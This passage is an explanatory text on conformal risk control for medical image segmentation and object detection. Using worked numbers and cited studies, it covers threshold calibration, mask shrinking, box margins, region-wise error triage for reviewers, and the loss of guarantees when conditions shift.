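where $\alpha$ is the highest average loss that the user accepts. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next, unlabelled image as if the network were going to miss its polyp completely.

Suppose a hospital has 19 calibration images and accepts an average loss of 10%. It tries four thresholds for the pixel probability. A lower threshold marks more pixels.

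| Pixel threshold | Sum of the 19 losses | Plain average | Average with the extra 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.28 | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 7.0% | 11.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 2.0% | 6.9% |

The plain average would permit a threshold of 0.3, but the conformal rule requires 0.2. The margin shrinks as the number of calibration images grows. The rule also needs a minimum number of calibration images, which *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives as $1/\alpha - 1$ for this loss. That is 9 images for a limit $\alpha$ of 10% and 99 for 1%. At that minimum, the threshold would have to be low enough to miss nothing in any of the images.

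The expected loss on the new image is at most $\alpha$, regardless of how good the network is, if the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images. This means that any of the $n+1$ images could equally well have been the new one. The loss must also never rise as $\lambda$ increases, and it must be able to fall to $\alpha$ or below.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on polyp images, using 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing. With a limit of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were normally distributed, about 45% of the splits would have exceeded 10%. The guarantee allows this because it covers the average over many possible calibration sets as well as many new images. A hospital that calibrates once may therefore get a threshold with an average loss slightly above the limit.

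### How a system can meet the limit

A limit of 10% applies to the average loss across polyps, so an individual mask can cover less than 90% of its polyp. If the network outlines nine polyps perfectly and misses the tenth entirely, the average loss is 10%, and nothing in the output shows which image contains the missed polyp.

A weak network can also meet the limit on missed pixels by marking much more of each image, or even all of it, so two systems with the same guarantee can differ greatly in usefulness. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) describes a way to train a polyp segmentation network to perform well after calibration. At the same limits on the share of missed pixels, this training reduced the false positive rate by 23% to 42%. A guarantee on missed pixels should therefore be reported with the number of falsely marked pixels.

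Some important measures, such as precision, can rise or fall as a detector outputs more boxes, depending on whether the added boxes are correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the standard rule can fail by almost any amount for such measures. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantees to them and applies them to the IoU and false discovery rate of tumour masks. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the standard rule still works approximately when it chooses among $m$ fixed settings using $n$ images. The average loss may then exceed the limit by an amount of the order of $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. For 100 settings and 1,000 images, this is about 0.07 before a constant factor, which is large compared with a limit of 0.10.

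### Shrinking a mask to remove false pixels

The polyp example enlarges a mask to limit missed pixels. In *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, Mossina and Friedrich (2025) shrink a mask to limit false-positive pixels. They control the probability that the error in an image exceeds a chosen limit, rather than the average error.

One version of the method shrinks a mask by repeatedly removing its outermost layer of pixels. For each calibration image, it counts how many layers it must remove until the remaining false pixels make up no more than, say, 1% of the original mask. It sorts these counts and takes the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 19 images and a confidence of 90%, this is the 18th smallest. If 12 images need no shrinking and the others need 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 15 layers, the 18th smallest count is 6, so the method removes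 six layers from every new mask, including those that were already accurate.

The second version raises the pixel threshold instead of removing layers. Mossina and Friedrich tested both on polyp images, using about 250 calibration images and a confidence of 90%.

| Allowed false share | Images within the limit, original masks | Images within the limit, higher threshold | Area kept | Images within the limit, layers removed | Area kept |
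|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 93% | 70% | 90% | 58% |
| 1% | 17% | 93% | 53% | 90% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 91% | 47% | 91% | 11% |

Both versions reached the target but discarded much of the mask, including many correct pixels. With an allowed share of 1% and a higher pixel threshold, correct pixels fell from 87% of the original mask's area to 53%.

The false share is also easy to misread, because the method divides by the area of the original mask. Suppose a mask of 1,000 pixels shrinks to 50, of which 10 are false. The false share is 10/1,000 = 1%, although 20% of the remaining mask is wrong. Mossina and Friedrich chose this definition because dividing by the remaining area could make the share rise as the mask shrinks, which would break the guarantee. An empty mask always meets the limit on the false share. They also show a case where the small remaining mask contains only false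 pixels.

### Missed objects and enlarged boxes

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) was an early application of these methods to bounding boxes, specifically boxes around railway signals.

That paper treats a detector's output as a variable set of boxes, which may be empty. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to a detector's whole output. They first calibrate the score threshold, which determines how many boxes remain, and then a margin to add around each box and a rule for listing several possible classes, such as "boat or plane".

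A wider margin makes a box more likely to contain the whole object but less precise. In the first IoU example, the car's predicted box was 100 pixels wide, 60 high and 20 pixels too far to the right. Adding a margin of 20 pixels on every side makes it contain the annotated box, but increases its area from 6,000 to 14,000 pixels. The IoU falls from 0.67 to 0.43, so the enlarged box satisfies a containment rule but would count as a false positive under the usual IoU rule. Andéol and colleagues suggest using uncertainty estimates such as MetaDetect's to enlarge doubtful boxes more than reliable ones.

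Missed objects are harder to control than missed pixels. A segmentation network can always eliminate missed pixels by marking the whole image, but a detector that has no well-placed box for a pedestrian after NMS will miss that pedestrian even at a score threshold of zero. Spurious boxes can satisfy a limit that concerns only the number of boxes. For example, three boxes on lamp posts would satisfy it in an image with three undetected pedestrians.

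In a study of PET/CT scans by Zheng and Ray, a single threshold could limit the share of missed tumour volume but not the rate of missed lesions, because no threshold recovers a lesion the network never responded to. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) cites this study.

### Choosing the regions that a reviewer sees

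Paul and colleagues leave the mask unchanged and mark where a reviewer should check it. A second network estimates the probability of an error at every pixel, and conformal risk control determines how many pixels to mark. The loss is the share of wrong pixels outside the marked area, including both false positives and false negatives.

A single threshold for the whole image can keep the share of unmarked errors within the limit and still leave an entire region of errors unmarked. Suppose a mask has 900 wrong pixels along its outline and 100 in a separate part of the lesion that the network missed. If the marked area covers 800 of the outline pixels and none of the other 100, only 20% of the errors are unmarked, but the reviewer never sees the missed part.

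Paul and colleagues calibrate one threshold for a band of five pixels on either side of the predicted outline and another for the rest of the image. For each region, they use only calibration images with errors in that region, so images without errors do not lower the average. They tested this on photographs of skin lesions and ultrasound images of the breast, with a limit of 20% for each region.

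| Images | Unseen errors away from the outline, one threshold | Unseen errors away from the outline, two thresholds | Marked area, one threshold | Marked area, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 31.8% | 19.3% | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| Breast ultrasound | 36.4% | 20.9% | 15.1% | 20.0% |

The single threshold met its overall limit on both datasets, leaving about 18% of all errors unmarked, but it missed a third of the distant errors. The two thresholds corrected most of this but marked a larger area for review. In one in 20 ultrasound images, they marked at least 38.5% of the image.

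The value of 20.9% is consistent with the guarantee, which again covers an average over many calibrations. When the researchers re-split the calibration and test images 500 times, the average for ultrasound was 19.3%, but 43% of the splits exceeded 20%. Without the extra 1 in the formula, the average was 21.4% and 64% of the splits exceeded 20%. The extra 1 matters here because only 49 calibration images had errors away from the outline.

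A stricter rule allows, for each region, at most a 5% probability that an individual image exceeds 20%. It roughly doubled the marked area, to 23.7% for skin lesions and 38.6% for ultrasound. A hospital that wants protection against bad individual cases, rather than just a good average, therefore has to review much more.

Poorer error estimates give a reviewer more to check. With a simpler network that saw only a few neighbouring pixels at a time, calibration still met both limits on the skin images, but the marked area grew from 11.4% to 17.8%. Even the better network responded only weakly to one small lesion that the segmentation network had missed entirely, and the two thresholds marked only part of it. The guarantee allows such cases as long as the average is low enough. The study did not test whether the marked areas help reviewers work faster or correct more errors.

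### When conditions change

The guarantee no longer applies if new images differ from the calibration images. Paul and colleagues applied the thresholds from their skin-lesion dataset to 200 images from another collection. The share of unseen errors rose to 21.4% near the outline and 26.2% elsewhere, both above the 20% limit.

They then recalibrated the two thresholds with 100 of the new images and tested them on the other 100, repeating this for 100 random splits. The averages fell to 19.1% and 19.3%, while the marked area grew from 13.9% to 16.2%. Neither network needed retraining. But 41% of the test halves still exceeded the limit away from the outline. In addition, 100 images may not be enough elsewhere, because only images with errors in the relevant region count. A new segmentation network also requires recalibration because it makes different errors.

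Even if the overall mix of conditions stays the same, an average error rate can meet a limit while the rate in some conditions far exceeds it. Suppose 90% of a car's calibration images show clear weather and 10% show fog, and the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 55% in fog. If every image contains the same number of pedestrians, the average is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, which meets a limit of 10%. During a foggy week, the same detector and threshold would miss more than half of the pedestrians.

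Because neighbouring video frames are so similar, a thousand calibration images from ten drives provide little evidence about an eleventh drive. Treating each drive as one calibration example would be safer, but ten examples are barely enough for a limit of 10%. Calibrating separately for fog, rain and darkness would make the limit hold in each condition, if the developer has enough labelled drives in each and the car can recognise the current condition.
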